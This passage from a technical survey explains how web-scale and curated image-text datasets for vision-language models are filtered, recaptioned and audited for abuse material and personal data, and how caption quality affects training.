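4. The software discards texts of fewer than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, along with redundant, oversized and possibly malicious files.
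5. CLIP encodes each image and its text. The software drops English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26.

The last step removed about 90% of the 50 billion candidates. A shop's bicycle photo with the alt-text "red touring bicycle" will probably be kept, because the image and text vectors will point in fairly similar directions, but the same photo with "free delivery, order today" will probably be removed. The method saves the labour of human review, but it also passes CLIP's blind spots on to the new corpus. A correct caption for an object that CLIP doesn't recognise gets a low score and is removed. Schuhmann and colleagues used a small version of CLIP, the only one available when they started, and expected that a larger one would have wrongly kept and wrongly removed fewer pairs.

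LAION distributes a table of image addresses, texts and scores, and users download the images themselves. This keeps the release small and spares LAION from hosting the images. It also means LAION cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, built a larger pool, CommonPool, to find out which filters work best. They report what was left after each step:

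| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Distinct address-text pairs in Common Crawl, 2014 to 2022 | About 88 billion |
| Links they tried to download | About 40 billion |
| Successful downloads | 16.8 billion |
| After removing unsafe images and texts | 13.6 billion |
| After removing near-copies of test images | 13.1 billion |
| Random sample released as CommonPool | 12.8 billion |

Duplicates were removed in two passes. The first compared image addresses and texts to keep the same pair from entering the dataset repeatedly, though a picture stored at two addresses still counted as two. The second compared the images themselves with those in the test sets, because a model could otherwise score well on a test picture by having trained on a copy.

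CommonPool has no similarity cut-off, so Gadre and colleagues could use it to compare filters. They trained a CLIP model on each filtered set with the same settings and showed each model 12.8 billion samples in total. Models trained on smaller sets therefore saw each pair more often, about nine times for the smallest sets.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
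| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION's rule for English pairs | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP similarity | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Top 30%, and similar to ImageNet pictures | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |

Discarding almost nine-tenths of the pool improved the model, and the best-performing subset became DataComp-1B. Its lead on ImageNet is partly due to the filter, which selected images resembling ImageNet's. Its lead on the average score is smaller, and LAION's rule did slightly better at matching images with captions (62.0% against 60.8%). On the smallest pool, of 12.8 million pairs, the combined filter did worse than filtering by image-text similarity alone. All these tests used CLIP models, so they are good evidence about choosing data for an encoder but only indirect evidence about choosing data for training a language model on images.

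### Pages with the images left in place

An image-text pair separates an image from the rest of its page. Interleaved corpora instead keep each page's main text and images in their original order, after removing menus, advertisements and poor-quality pages. For example, a page on repairing a bicycle remains a sequence of paragraphs and photographs, in which a paragraph may refer to something shown two photographs earlier.

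*OBELICS* (2023), from a team led by Hugging Face, contains 141 million such pages from Common Crawl, with 353 million images and 115 billion text tokens, or about two and a half images and 800 tokens per page. *OmniCorpus* (2024) contains 8.6 billion images and about 1.7 trillion text tokens.

The text in these corpora is better written than alt-text but less closely tied to any one picture. Many developers use both kinds of data. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) compared documents from OBELICS and OmniCorpus with captions from LAION's cleaned release, and found that the documents act much more like ordinary text in training than the captions do.

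### What billions of pairs add

Larger web datasets contain more examples of rare objects. If a tool appears in one web image out of ten million, a random sample of 1.2 million images, the size of ImageNet, would most likely contain none. A sample the size of CLIP's training set would contain about 40, and one the size of LAION-5B nearly 600. For common objects, the gain from more data is small. Schuhmann and colleagues trained two CLIP models on the same number of samples, one drawn from 2.3 billion English pairs and the other from 400 million. The first classified 75.4% of ImageNet images correctly, and the second 73.9%.

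In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched a random 0.1% of CommonPool for a list of about 48,000 well-known living people and found 45,829 of the names. These names appeared in 113,000 samples, an average of two to three per name, although a few politicians and athletes accounted for a large share. In the full pool, the average would be around 2,500. A model can learn to connect faces with names from a corpus like this, but not from a few million hand-written captions of kitchens and street scenes.

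LAION-5B brought an even larger gain in non-English data. It has 2.26 billion pairs in more than 100 languages other than English, while the largest earlier multilingual collection known to Schuhmann and colleagues had about 36 million. About 240 million of LAION-5B's pairs are in Russian. English still has more pairs than all the other identified languages combined.

Web images also contain a lot of text, on signs and packaging and in screenshots and scanned forms. Hong and colleagues ran text-recognition software over their sample of 12.8 million images, and a second program flagged possible personal names in the text from 3.3 million of them. Many of the flags were wrong, but the recognition software had evidently found text in at least a quarter of the images. Models can learn to read from such images if the caption repeats some of the text.

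### Captions that say little about the image

Schuhmann and colleagues show a few captions from LAION-5B. A search for a pink photo of Tokyo returned a picture captioned "pink, japan, aesthetic image", and a search for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset returned one captioned "sun snow dog". A graphic design palette was captioned only "Color Palettes". These were the top results of their searches, so the captions match their images better than much of the corpus does. Other alt-text consists of keywords for search engines or was corrupted.

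Loosely matched captions harm training in different ways depending on the task. In contrastive training, if a batch contains two images of palettes, the caption "Color Palettes" fits both, but the loss treats one pairing as false and pushes that image's vector away from the caption's. When a model is trained to predict captions, nothing in a picture of Tokyo indicates that "aesthetic" should follow "japan". The model can still lower its loss by learning how such captions usually continue, but it then tends to write plausible text that the image does not support.

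In *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) had people mark which words in 100 web-scale captions related directly to the image. Only 31.3% of the words did. The paper gives the invented example of a caption that includes a house's address and sale price, when a viewer could confirm only the house, the front yard and the lawn from the image.

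For some purposes, a caption only needs to name the objects in a picture. Google replaced five billion of the 6.6 billion captions used to train its BASIC model with lists of the objects in each picture, and the model still did very well on ImageNet. But ImageNet only tests whether a model can name an object. A model trained entirely on such lists would learn little about how the objects are arranged or who is in the picture.

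### Giving more weight to words that depend on the image

Chen and colleagues propose a method called PRIOR that leaves the captions as they are and changes how much each word counts. They first train a language model on captions alone, without the images. This reference model learns what people tend to write in captions. For each token $t_i$ it gives a probability $p_r(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ based only on the words before it, and the token's weight is

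$$w_i = 1 - p_r(t_i \mid t_{<i}).$$

A token that the reference model can guess easily gets a weight near zero. The vision-language model then trains on the weighted loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRIOR}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{k\,w_i}{\sum_{j} w_j}\,\log p(t_i \mid v, t_{<i}),$$

where $v$ is the image and $k$ the number of tokens in the caption.

Suppose the reference model gives the four words in the caption "brown dog for sale" probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Their weights are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which sum to 2.1. Multiplying each weight by 4/2.1 gives 1.71, 1.14, 0.95 and 0.19, so "brown" counts nine times as much as "sale". The scaled weights sum to four, the number of words, which keeps the loss on its usual scale and lets the developer use the same learning rate.

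In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on about five million captions, as the reference model. They joined a CLIP encoder to a three-billion-parameter Llama model through an MLP and trained only the MLP on about three million pairs, once with PRIOR and once with the ordinary loss. They then gave both versions 20 steps of instruction tuning so that they could answer benchmark questions. PRIOR scored 19% higher than the ordinary loss on average, and 8% higher in a design without a separate encoder.

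The 19% needs some care, because 20 steps is very little instruction tuning. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues repeat the comparison with up to 1,000 steps:

| Benchmark | Ordinary loss, 20 steps | PRIOR, 20 steps | Ordinary loss, 1,000 steps | PRIOR, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | 576.2 | 917.6 | 947.0 | 1,037.9 |
| MME, reasoning | 207.5 | 220.4 | 241.6 | 254.3 |
| MMStar | 30.9 | 33.3 | 37.3 | 38.6 |
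| POPE | 68.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 77.1 |
| MMBench | 38.3 | 40.1 | 54.1 | 60.0 |
| SEEDBench | 36.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 54.0 |

The six relative gains average 19% after 20 steps and 9% after 1,000. More than half of the 19% comes from one benchmark, MME perception, on which the ordinary model had fallen from 767 at an earlier checkpoint to 576. The advantage remains with longer tuning, however, and it grew slightly on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. That growth would be expected if the method discourages guessing from text.

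Simpler ways of weighting words helped less. On MME perception after 20 steps, giving more weight to rare words scored 588, and using CLIP's attention to find the relevant words scored 655. The reference model also has to capture the style of captions. Using an off-the-shelf Llama 3 8B as the reference raised the MME perception score to 703 but lowered the MMBench score to 31.4, well below the score with the ordinary loss.

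A weakness of PRIOR is that it gives high weights to words that are hard to guess without the image, even when they are names or prices that the image doesn't help predict. In one caption about a hand-painted ceramic vase, the craftsman's first name got a weight of 0.98, while "hand-painted" got 0.65 and "ceramic" 0.55. Chen and colleagues justify their method with the difference between a word's log-probability with the image and without it. That difference would be small for the craftsman's name, because seeing the vase doesn't make the name easier to guess. But PRIOR uses only the probability without the image, which can be computed once and stored.

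The method adds little overhead to an existing training run, as long as the reference model and the vision-language model split text into the same tokens. However, the test was small, with three million pairs and a frozen language model, so it is unclear whether the gain would last through joint training on billions of pairs.

### Rewriting captions by machine

A more common remedy is to replace the caption. In machine recaptioning, an existing captioning model writes new text for each image, and the developer trains on the new text or on a mixture of old and new. The caption "Color Palettes" might become a sentence that lists five colors in order. Almost every word then relates to the image, and the developer can request the level of detail that the next training stage needs.

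The new caption can contain only information from the image or from the captioning model's training. For the photo originally captioned "pink, japan, aesthetic image", the model might describe a street under pink light without mentioning Japan. People's names, places, dates and product names are most likely to be lost, since they often cannot be determined from the image alone. These details are also what make web data worth collecting at such a scale. Recaptioning can also narrow the range of languages and wording, and if the captioning model mistakes one bird for another, it will repeat the mistake every time that bird appears. Chen and colleagues similarly object that training data written by a stronger model cannot be much better than that model's own quality allows.

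CapsFusion, the collection of 120 million pairs that Chen and colleagues used, is meant to combine both kinds of information by having a language model merge each web caption with a machine-written one. Their count of relevant words came from these merged captions, so merging apparently leaves plenty of text that the image doesn't support. A sensible compromise is to use machine captions for visual detail and keep some of the original text for names and rare subjects.

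Rewriting also replaces any slur or private name in the old caption, but the image stays the same.

### Abuse material and hateful content

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and further images that outside organisations later confirmed. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* traces the images to a wide range of sites, including mainstream social media. Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected items.

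The investigation relied mainly on hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so researchers can search for matches without looking at the pictures. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint, so only exact copies match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA computes a perceptual hash from the image's appearance and can also match resized or recompressed copies. Neither kind of hash can identify unlisted images, so Thiel also used classifiers and looked at the nearest neighbours of known images, meaning the pictures with the most similar feature vectors. Keeping a hash of each original image also helps to detect later tampering with a web corpus.

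LAION withdrew the corpus immediately and the following August published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) compared its stored hashes with 16.2 million from two child-protection organisations and with another list from Thiel, then removed 2,236 links. LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The check covered only material on the lists in July 2024, and it could have missed altered copies because the stored hashes were cryptographic.

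LAION's figures show why the choice of list matters. The two organisations' lists matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089 were found only through Thiel's list. A project that checked its data against the organisations' lists alone would have missed almost half of the links.

Schuhmann and colleagues tried to remove illegal images from the original release by comparing CLIP features. For other offensive content, they attached a score and let users decide what to remove. Most of the abuse images that LAION later matched scored above 0.99 out of 1, meaning the classifier had already rated them very likely to be sexual. The research version of Re-LAION-5B now excludes the 65 million pairs that both score above 0.95 and contain suspicious keywords. A stricter version excludes all 176 million pairs that score above 0.45. LAION still concludes that current filters alone are not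 reliable enough to keep abuse material out, and recommends hash lists from expert organisations.

These checks concern one corpus. Stanford scanned only LAION-5B, as Fortune (2023) noted, so other public collections may contain similar material.

Hateful content is harder to define, and there are no hash lists for it. Earlier audits found racial slurs and pornographic imagery in LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites findings of hateful content and misogynistic stereotypes in LAION-5B, and notes that many filters concentrate on sexual material and handle violence and gore poorly. Gadre and colleagues used one classifier for explicit images and another for obscene, sexual or threatening text, which together flagged about 19% of their downloads. An ordinary portrait with a demeaning but polite caption can pass both classifiers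 and still do harm, because neither the image nor the text contains anything they are designed to detect.

*MONET* (2026) combines several filters to remove unsafe images from a collection for training image generators. It keeps only the LAION images that are also in the stricter Re-LAION release, which removed 1.29 million. It then runs three detectors over the whole collection and drops any image that at least one of them flags, which removed another 1.19 million and left 118.6 million. If each detector missed one unsafe image in ten and their errors were independent, all three would miss one in a thousand. Detectors tend to fail on the same difficult images, however, so the real rate is likely to be higher. The rule also discards every harmless image that any detector wrongly flags. Finally, the team inspected 100 neighbours of a small set of known unsafe images and found no more. This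 is reassuring about images of those kinds, but the inspection could not have found kinds that were missing from the starting set.

### Personal data

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a sample of 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool. It contained credit cards, driver's licences, passports and social security numbers. One image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. They confirmed that 168 résumés belonged to real people by matching at least three details with an online profile, and estimated from this that the full pool has between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. The true number is probably higher, because they searched for only a few English keywords and could not confirm people without a public profile.

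CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default. To check how well this works, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images. In 1,445 of them, it found faces where CommonPool's detector had found none, and a manual check confirmed real human faces in 854. At that rate, at least 100 million images in CommonPool contain unblurred faces. Most of the faces were smaller than 400 square pixels and hard to identify, but others were clear, and 48 of the 854 images showed a child. The blurring is also optional, and the file of face locations that the program uses for blurring could help someone collect images of faces.

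Text filters also make mistakes when they search for personal data, because they rely largely on patterns such as a certain number of digits in a row. They flag random numbers as bank accounts and miss details that follow no pattern, such as a sentence about someone's illness. Hong and colleagues had to check the flagged items by hand, which is feasible for thousands of images but not for billions. In Conceptual 12M, an older collection of 12 million pairs, a placeholder replaces people's names, according to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025). Where the replacement worked, it keeps a model from learning the names of private individuals from the captions, along with those of public figures such as the president.

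Removing an item after release is difficult. By April 2025, 21.4% of the sample's links no longer worked, about a fifth of them because the website refused access. The captions are still in the table, and earlier downloads still include the images. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a LAION author replied that the website hosting them was responsible. The fact that the data was public does not settle the legal position either. The European Union's data protection law covers personal data whatever its source, while California's exempts much of what people have published themselves.

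### Whether filtering makes the finished model safer

Copying and spreading abuse images and medical records is harmful in itself, which is a good reason to remove them whatever the effect on the model. There is little evidence on whether a vision-language model trained on filtered data behaves more safely.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* links the social biases of encoders to the corpora they learned from. But removing information from the images does not always keep a model from learning it. Hong and colleagues point out that models trained on CommonPool with blurred faces could still classify people's race and gender far better than chance. Either the models learned enough from the faces left unblurred, or they used other cues such as clothing. Gadre and colleagues' comparison of filters offers little evidence on how filtering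 affects bias, because its 38 tests measure accuracy.

More direct work exists for image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) studies how contaminated training data affects text-to-image models, but excludes illegal categories because its team could not lawfully train on them. Image generators do harm by producing pictures like those in their training data, whereas a vision-language model answers in text, and much of the knowledge that could make its answers dangerous comes from the language model's training before it was shown any images. Cleaning the image data does not remove that knowledge. It also does not stop the model from losing its ability to refuse harmful requests. LLaMA-2 Chat lost many of its refusals during visual training even though the data had been filtered for safety.

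Some harmful images may be useful in training. If a user shows a model a picture of a bomb and asks "How do I make the object in this picture?", the model has to recognise the bomb in order to refuse. If no bomb ever appeared in its training data, the encoder might give the picture much the same features as a harmless bundle of pipes, and the language model would lack the information it needs to refuse. Existing safety filters lend this argument some support, because LAION's detectors and DataComp's image classifier all use CLIP features and so depend on an encoder that can already distinguish harmful pictures from harmless ones.

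The argument supports leaving web data unfiltered less strongly than it may seem to. DataComp's classifier learned from a separate labelled set on top of general features, which suggests that a model can learn to recognise a category without seeing it constantly in raw web pairs. Those pairs may also match a violent image with an approving caption, and a model trained to predict captions will learn the approval along with the image. A small labelled set that pairs harmful images with accurate descriptions or refusals could teach recognition without teaching approval. It could not include abuse images of children, which developers may not lawfully keep for this purpose. Hash matching has the advantage of not requiring a model trained on those images.

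A proper test would train two vision-language models on the same corpus, with violent and hateful images removed for one of them. It would then give both models the same safety training and compare how often each refuses harmful requests and harmless ones.

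## Using smaller curated image-text sets

Web image-text pairs expose a vision-language model to a wide range of content, but their text rarely describes the image closely. For a curated set, someone selects the images, and people or models write the text for training. These sets range from a few hundred thousand to tens of millions of pairs, compared with billions in a web corpus.

### What curated sets add

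The most visible difference is caption length. Captions in COCO, an older hand-captioned set, average 11 words, while those that Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) collected for the Molmo models in *Molmo and PixMo* average 196. A caption that long has to mention the background, the positions of objects and any lettering, so the next-token loss also trains the model on parts of the image that a short caption skips.

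Captions seldom repeat everything on a form or chart, so documents need a different kind of training data. Deitke and colleagues had a language model write code that generated 255,000 images of charts, tables and documents. The language model then used the code, which contained the exact values, to write 2.3 million question-answer pairs.

To teach a model to count, annotators named something in a picture and pointed to every instance of it. This produced 2.3 million question-and-points pairs on 223,000 images, along with questions about things that are absent from the picture. The model learns to write the coordinates of each object and then the total. On PixMo-Count, a test made by the same team, a model trained this way was right 86.3% of the time, compared with 80.2% for a model trained to give only the number. With random coordinates but the right number of points, accuracy was 76.3%,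 so the extra text alone does not explain the gain.

Instruction sets also teach a model what form its answers should take. When a user asked InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, to explain in detail whether a picture was unusual, it answered "yes". In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute this partly to training questions that didn't specify how long the answer should be. For LLaVA-1.5, they added a request for a single word or phrase to the short-answer questions, and the model learned to be brief when asked.

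### Who writes the text

| Set | Size | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, connector stage | 558,000 pairs | BLIP, an early captioning model |
| LLaVA-1.5, instruction tuning | 665,000 examples | People and language models |
| ShareGPT4V | 100,000 captions, then 1.2 million | GPT-4V, then a captioner trained on its captions |
| PixMo-Cap | 712,000 images | People speaking, with a language model as editor |
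| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, mid-training | 85 million pairs | A captioning model |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, instruction tuning | 22 million examples | Many existing sets |

The images in LLaVA-1.5's 558,000 image-text pairs come from LAION and two smaller web collections, and their captions, generated by BLIP, average 54 characters. The first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used 595,000 pairs filtered from the web collection Conceptual Captions. Text-only GPT-4 generated that model's 158,000 instruction examples from human-written captions and object coordinates, without the images.

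In *ShareGPT4V*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4V write 100,000 captions from the images themselves. They wrote a separate prompt for each kind of image, so that the caption of a landmark, for example, would include its name and location. The captions average 942 characters. They then trained their own captioner on these captions and used it to describe 1.2 million images, which took about 44 A100 GPU-days. Ten volunteers compared the two captioners on 100 images. They preferred GPT-4V 38% of the time and the new captioner 35%, and otherwise saw no difference.

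Deitke and colleagues wanted to collect captions without using another vision-language model. Annotators who type tend to mention only a few obvious objects, and they can paste in a chatbot's answer. The team therefore asked annotators to describe each image aloud for 60 to 90 seconds, and kept the recordings as proof that they had done so. A language model without access to the image then turned the transcripts into captions. For a companion set of 162,000 questions and answers, a language model drafted each answer from a caption and the text recognised in the image, and the annotator had it revised until it was correct.

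*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) built 85 million image-text pairs from web and research images, some of them from DataComp-1B and OBELICS. An encoder matched each image to the nearest entries in a list of 500,000 concepts. The team then sampled images in inverse proportion to how common their concepts were, so images of rare concepts were more likely to be chosen. A captioning model wrote new English and Chinese captions for the selected images. In a test with two million images, the balanced sample beat a random one on 25 of 27 benchmarks.

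### Open sets in use in 2026

Developers still train on much of this data. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) reuses the 85 million pairs and the 22 million instruction examples unchanged, and adds video data, including Molmo2, the successor to the Molmo collection. For counting and pointing, *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) combines PixMo with newer sets such as CLOC and MixCount.

The data pool for *Apertus 1.5* (2026) includes some of the larger instruction sets now available, with 24.8 million samples from Innovator-VL Instruct, 7.2 million from the LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 instruction set, 4.8 million from SenseNova-SI-8M and 4.1 million from Nemotron-Image-Training-3. The Innovator-VL samples total 65.2 billion tokens. PixMo contributes only 117,100 samples from its caption-based questions and 41,800 from its annotator-written questions.

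*GPIC* (2026) offers 100 million images with model-written captions in four lengths. The dataset is intended for image generators, but its captions could also be used to train a vision-language model.

### Errors that pass from one model to the next

As with machine recaptioning of web data, any model trained on a captioner's output is trained to reproduce the captioner's mistakes. If that model is also a captioner, it can repeat those mistakes in captions for images that the first captioner never processed.

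A captioner trained on another model's captions can copy that model's phrasing. In Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-4V describes trees near a station as "adding a touch of nature", and the captioner trained on its output uses the same words about a different railway picture. A captioner can also copy false details. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that model-written captions improved video retrieval but lowered classification accuracy. The team suspected that the cause was repetitive phrasing, which it found in about 3% of the captions, and used a small language model to rewrite them.

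Like loosely matched web captions, accurate captions can encourage a model to guess if they quote text that the encoder cannot resolve, such as the words on a distant sign. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated much less at a higher image resolution, even though its instruction data contained the same errors. They concluded that a model may tolerate a few false captions but learns to hallucinate if too many captions describe details it can't see.

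Developers can test a captioner before using it on millions of images. For *GPIC*, people corrected model-written captions for 1,520 images, and the team scored candidate captioners against these on counting, spatial relations, attributes and text. Scoring each skill separately is useful because a fluent caption can still get counts wrong. However, people who start from a model's draft may overlook what it left out.

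Human-written captions do not always produce a better model than machine-written ones. When Deitke and colleagues replaced their human captions with GPT-4o's on the same images, their model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose slightly, from 76.9 to 77.5. This suggests that a strong captioning model is a reasonable substitute for people on ordinary images, though the benchmarks may miss errors that GPT-4o makes only on unusual ones.

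### How much caption quality matters

Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, tested how caption quality affects the finished model. Following the LLaVA-1.5 design, they paired either CLIP or the stronger DFN-CLIP encoder with one of several language models of about seven billion parameters. Each model either trained for one pass over short captions or PixMo-Cap, or skipped the caption stage. All models then trained for one pass over LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, which updated the connector and the language model. The encoder stayed frozen throughout.

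The first number in each cell below is the average accuracy on four classification tests, covering flowers, pets, food and the general categories of ImageNet. Each question offered five answers, and the wrong ones were labels that another CLIP model easily confused with the right one. The second number is the average on MMMU, MMBench and MMStar, which are general benchmarks.

| Encoder and language model | Trained on captions | No caption stage | Short captions | PixMo captions |
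|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Vicuna | Connector | 52.8 / 39.3 | 57.9 / 41.2 | 57.8 / 41.6 |
| DFN-CLIP, Vicuna | Connector | 52.9 / 38.2 | 61.2 / 41.4 | 58.8 / 43.4 |
| CLIP, Qwen2 | Connector | 61.4 / 48.6 | 63.0 / 48.3 | 60.5 / 47.6 |
| DFN-CLIP, Qwen2 | Connector | 66.8 / 46.0 | 68.0 / 49.5 | 66.6 / 49.4 |
| CLIP, Qwen2-Instruct | Connector | 59.7 / 48.4 | 63.2 / 49.9 | – |
| DFN-CLIP, Qwen2-Instruct | Connector | 61.7 / 43.4 | 70.2 / 50.9 | – |
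| DFN-CLIP, Qwen2 | Connector and language model | – | 73.4 / 49.9 | 72.3 / 49.4 |

Over the first four rows, short captions added 4.0 points on classification and 2.1 on the general benchmarks, compared with no caption stage. The detailed PixMo captions added 2.4 and 2.5 points respectively, 1.6 less than the short captions on classification and 0.4 more on the general benchmarks.

Ghosh and colleagues suspected that a connector trained alone could not make full use of good captions. They trained only the connector for the first 20% of the caption stage and then unfroze the language model. Classification improved by 5.4 points with short captions and 5.7 with PixMo's, while the general scores hardly changed. PixMo's captions still trailed the short ones by about a point, so training the language model did not give the better captions an advantage.

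Other choices mattered more. Replacing Vicuna with Qwen2 raised classification scores by an average of 7.5 points and general benchmark scores by a similar amount. After a caption stage, the stronger encoder added 4.5 points on classification and 1.2 on the general benchmarks.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The released LLaVA-1.5 scored 59.3 on classification, but Ghosh and colleagues' reproduction of the same recipe scored 57.9. That 1.4-point gap is almost as large as the average difference between the two caption sets.

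It is also unclear how poor the short captions were. Ghosh and colleagues describe them as web text from Conceptual Captions, averaging 9.8 words, and give "front panel bracket cover for suzuki" as an example. That description matches the first LLaVA's data, but LLaVA-1.5's captions come from BLIP.

#### Reports that better captions help

Chen and colleagues compared captions more cleanly by keeping the 558,000 images and the training procedure the same and changing only the text. Replacing BLIP's captions with those from their own captioner raised scores from 66.2 to 68.3 on MMBench, from 66.9 to 68.9 on SEED-Bench, and from 1,521.6 to 1,539.8 on MME perception.

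Deitke and colleagues also found a benefit, with their average across 11 benchmarks rising from 74.9 without PixMo-Cap to 76.9 with all of it. Training on 158,000 images with ShareGPT captions left the average at 74.9, while 178,000 PixMo images raised it to 76.3. The gap was much larger on the team's own measure of how complete and accurate the model's captions were, where the model trained on ShareGPT captions scored 36.3 and the one trained on PixMo images scored 51.6. People preferred the model trained without PixMo-Cap to the standard one in only 35% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

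The reported gains on question-answering benchmarks are only about two points, and Ghosh and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size. Several differences in setup could also have made the effect smaller in their experiment.

The frozen encoder is the best-supported explanation. Chen and colleagues trained the second half of the encoder along with the connector and language model, and they also report what happened when they froze it:

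| | MME perception | MMBench | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original captions | 1,510.7 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
| New captions, encoder frozen | 1,515.2 | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| New captions, half the encoder trained | 1,567.4 | 68.8 | 69.7 |

Nearly all of the gain on MME perception, and about half of it on the other two benchmarks, depended on training the encoder. Training on detailed captions can make an encoder preserve details it would otherwise discard. If the encoder is frozen, the captions can only train the rest of the model to use the details the encoder already preserves.

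The choice of test probably matters too. Recognising a breed of dog requires having seen its name beside its picture. A ten-word web caption may contain little besides the breed's name, while a 196-word caption may describe the dog's collar and the sofa behind it without naming the breed. PixMo might have done better on a measure of detailed description, like Deitke and colleagues'. Ghosh and colleagues also changed the images along with the captions, so the short-caption set may have covered more of the tested categories.

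Image resolution is a weaker explanation. Molmo splits each image into as many as 12 overlapping crops during training, and its average score fell from 76.9 to 62.8 when Deitke and colleagues used a single low-resolution view. Ghosh and colleagues used inputs of 336 or 378 pixels a side, which may be too coarse to show much of what PixMo's captions describe. But Chen and colleagues saw a gain at 336 pixels.

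Detailed captions can make results worse under some training objectives. *TIPSv2* (2026) trains an encoder partly by matching images to captions. Long captions alone did worse than simpler ones because the extra detail made the matching too easy. Alternating between long and short captions worked better than using either alone.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Ghosh and colleagues' result is good evidence that detailed captions help little in a small training run with a frozen encoder, at least on multiple-choice tests. It does not show that caption quality is unimportant when the encoder is also trained or when the model has to write descriptions.

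### Where to spend curated data

Short, cheap captions are enough for the connector stage, where performance soon plateaus anyway. Deitke and colleagues skipped this stage. They trained all of Molmo on PixMo-Cap from the start, with a higher learning rate for the connector so that it could catch up.

Detailed captions are better used for joint training, ideally with the encoder unfrozen and the image resolution high enough to show the details they mention. Ordinary text should stay in the training mixture. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), machine-rewritten captions improved the model's answers to questions about images but made it worse at predicting text. These captions resembled ordinary text less than the original web captions did.

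Examples that people have checked are the most expensive, and they belong in instruction tuning. Here the range of tasks appears to matter more than polished prose. Molmo's average score was 72.5 when Deitke and colleagues fine-tuned it only on academic datasets and 76.9 when they added the PixMo sets. Removing the synthetic documents lowered the average by 1.1 points, and removing the pointing data lowered it by 0.7. LLaVA-1.5 kept more than 98% of its performance when Liu and colleagues used a random half of its instruction data, so volume matters less than one might expect.

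Some of the instruction data should contain questions that are impossible to answer without the image. *V-GIFT* adds tasks such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated, and gets the best results by mixing them into instruction tuning rather than training on them in a separate stage. The added data needs to be only 3% to 10% of the size of the original data.

The data-curation company DatologyAI reports a much larger benefit from curation in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI, 2026). It removed duplicates and poor examples from a set of 10 million, rebalanced the rest and added synthetic tasks, then trained the connector and language model together on the same number of tokens as before. The average score over 20 benchmarks rose by 11.7 points. Four object-location tests account for much of this gain, and the other 16 benchmarks rose by about six points on average. Because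 the company changed several things at once, the result supports careful selection in general but provides little evidence about captions.

General curated sets rarely include examples of declining a harmful request. Neither the published breakdown of LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 examples nor the category list for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's 22 million has an entry for refusals, although LLaVA-1.5's text-only chats may contain a few. PixMo's questions about absent objects teach a model to say that something isn't there, which is a different skill from refusing to help. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) lists an "RAI" category, probably for "responsible AI", among its instruction data, and separate safety sets such as VLGuard exist. A developer who uses only the general sets will train the language model on millions of examples of answering questions about images and almost none of refusing.

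## Training the connector with the other parts frozen

A new connector usually starts with random weights, so its first visual tokens are unlike any input the language model was trained on. The connector stage corrects this by training only the connector on captioned images.

### How the error signal reaches the connector

Let $H$ be the encoder's features for an image, $C_\theta$ the connector, and $Z = C_\theta(H)$ the visual tokens. For a caption $c$ of $T$ tokens, the captioning loss is

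$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log P(c \mid Z) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(c_t \mid Z, c_{<t}).$$

Only the caption tokens count towards the loss, but the visual tokens affect every caption token's probability through attention. Some safety researchers add a term to this loss that concerns refusals.

Training needs to know how a small change in each connector weight would change the loss. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

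$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Z}\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial \theta}.$$

To get $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Z$, the software works backwards from the caption through every layer of the frozen language model.

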